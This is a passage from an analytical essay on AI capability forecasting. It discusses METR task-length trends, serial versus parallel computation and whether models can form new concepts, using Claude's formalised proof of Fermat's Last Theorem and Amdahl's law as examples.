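A checker can also be faulty. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that a bug in Lean let it accept a tiny, bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. It gives little reason to doubt Claude's proof, which follows an argument that mathematicians had already accepted. Such a bug would matter more for a result that only a computer had checked.

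Models went from roughly four steps to a proof of this size in 19 months, which is too fast for a gain of one step every few months. The single-trick view did much better in subjects where answers can be checked. Harth had warned that mathematics belongs to the easiest kind of sequential reasoning, and that models might do much worse where answers are hard to verify.

Greenblatt's doubling rates also held up well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's task-length measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. A one-hour task length in early 2025 would have grown to 32 hours after 20 months if it doubled every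 four months, but to only 10 hours if it doubled every six. Progress was therefore at least as fast as Greenblatt's faster rate.

Even people who study these trends professionally expected slower progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, notes that the trend up to 2025 implied a task length of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, that forecast looked much too low.

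Greenblatt had also given a 25% chance that AI would double the speed of AI research by June 2027, and a 50% chance by January 2031. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI alone was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026.

Task length is a rough measure, though. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the early doublings easy, but it doesn't explain the recent ones, which are all above 30 minutes.

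The gap between tests and ordinary work is a stronger objection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths people infer from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. Naam says the difference is growing. Greenblatt said his forecast should be judged on tasks close to those in real software jobs, so the benchmark results alone don't confirm it.

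Harth's distinction between what can and can't be verified has held up better than his rate. METR's update included tasks that rely on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Harth had used philosophy as his example of a subject where models would struggle, because it has little relevant training data and almost no feedback. He called that part of his essay extremely speculative.

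It may also be wrong to extrapolate a steady trend. Harth and METR both suggest that a sufficiently general mind could work on a problem for any length of time, which would make its task length infinite. Growth would then have to become faster than exponential at some point. Better error-checking is one way this could happen, because the possible length of a chain rises without limit as the share of errors caught approaches 100%. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are very sensitive to how sharply the trend bends upwards, and that there is little data on this.

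### New steps and new concepts

In a comment on Harth's essay, Steven Byrnes distinguished a long sequence of steps from a tower of concepts, in which each concept relies on earlier ones. A child, for example, learns addition, then multiplication, then the rule that connects them, and perhaps much later modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of remainders). Models can use all of these concepts, but people built the tower and gave it to them. Byrnes doubted that models could have built it from scratch, and didn't expect that to change without a new kind of AI.

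Harth considers forming concepts the hardest kind of sequential reasoning. His examples include "dietary fibre", which groups many different molecules to make nutrition easier to think about. He also gives a two-sentence proof about abelian groups, a type of algebraic structure, and says that 99% of the work had already gone into the concepts it uses.

New concepts shorten chains of reasoning. If each level of concepts lets one step replace ten from the level below, three levels let one step replace 1,000. People make too many mistakes to follow thousands of small steps reliably, but with good concepts they rarely have to. This is another reason not to judge reasoning by the number of steps. A learner also has to retain each new concept to build on it, so Byrnes's point is partly about continual learning.

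Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is good evidence about whether AI can carry out a long series of reasoning steps, but not about whether it can come up with new concepts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been formalising the theorem himself, explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof follows a 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do.

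Other proofs from 2026 are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's doubts. The models that proved VP ≠ VNP and solved the Millennium Prize problem had no existing proof to follow. Those results show that AI can find new arguments, including some that experts had failed to find for decades, but the models still started from concepts that people had developed over centuries. The evidence would be stronger if a model invented a definition that mathematicians then found useful for many unrelated problems. Byrnes's full claim, about building the whole tower, is hard to test because nobody trains a leading model on data without human concepts. It also compares one AI system with a whole civilisation, since no person built the tower alone.

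### Steps in a brain and in a model

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of nerve cells to limit theories of the mind. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, set out the argument:

1. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second.
2. A nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond.
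3. The brain therefore completes these tasks in about 100 steps, one after another.

The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. Feldman and colleagues concluded that the brain must do a huge amount of work in parallel at each step. Their limit applies to quick responses, and a person who thinks for longer can take more steps.

We can use the same figures to estimate the serial depth of a day's work. A hundred steps in half a second is 200 a second. To allow for slower cells, we use a range of 100 to 200 a second, which gives 3 to 6 million steps in an eight-hour day. For a model with 100 layers that writes 50,000 tokens, the longest possible chain is 50,000 × 100, or 5 million, layers.

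The two totals match closely mainly because of how we chose to count. A layer isn't equivalent to one response of a nerve cell. Fabien Roger's estimate for GPT-3 implies about four serial operations per layer, which would make the model's total 20 million serial operations. Redwood's formula gives about 93 per layer for a large model, which would raise the total to 465 million. We also chose the number of tokens arbitrarily, and a model that writes 500,000 tokens has ten times the depth.

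Both figures are also upper limits, because nobody spends eight hours on one unbroken chain of thought, and much of a model's text may contribute nothing to its answer. The brain can also pass far more information from one step to the next. In the model's longest chain, only the written token links one forward pass to the next, and a choice from 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits. A single nerve cell also sends only a few bits at a time, but the brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, and its next step can depend on the state of a great many of them at once.

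The comparison makes it less plausible that timelines are long because models can't take enough serial steps. If current models do worse than people at a day's work, that probably isn't the reason.

### What total compute leaves out

Cotra's biological anchors and the AI Futures Project's "effective compute" both measure the computation that goes into AI as a single total. This treats 1,000 chips running for one day as equal to one chip running for 1,000 days. The two are equal for work that divides neatly into independent parts, but 1,000 chips may be hardly faster than one when each step depends on the one before.

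Liu and colleagues point to Amdahl's law, which gives the largest speed-up that extra processors can provide. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, and N processors share the rest, then:

Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the job is serial, 100 processors make it about 9.2 times as fast, and 10,000 make it just under 10 times as fast, which is the limit however many are added. But processors that are twice as fast halve the time for the whole job, including the serial part.

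A model's written reasoning has the same limit. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of a billion tokens takes 231 days, and extra chips may not help. To shorten that time, engineers have to make each operation faster, read the model's weights from memory faster, or reduce the delay while results travel between chips. Liu and colleagues therefore want hardware designers to work on faster sequential processing as well as more parallel processing. They give the example of the Cerebras CS-3, which keeps data on one very large chip so that it travels a shorter distance.

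This omission could make a forecast too early or too late. It would be too early if progress depends on long sequences of steps that more chips can't shorten, such as experiments that each need the result of the last. Training itself can involve such a sequence. Min estimates that training one large model in small batches could take more than 20 years. The forecast would be too late if models can gain a lot from longer chains of reasoning, because developers can lengthen those chains without a matching increase in training computation.

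So far, speed doesn't seem to be the main limit. At 50 tokens a second, the hypothetical 100-layer model would run its 5 million layers in about 17 minutes, while a person would take eight hours to do a similar number of steps. Many large jobs can also be split among agents, as the dozens working on Fermat's Last Theorem showed.

Serial computation may also affect how much data a model needs. Liu and colleagues argue that a model with too few serial steps needs exponentially many weights to solve an inherently serial problem, and that training those weights would take an exponentially large amount of data. A model that seems to learn slowly on such a problem might need far fewer examples if it had more steps to work out the answer.
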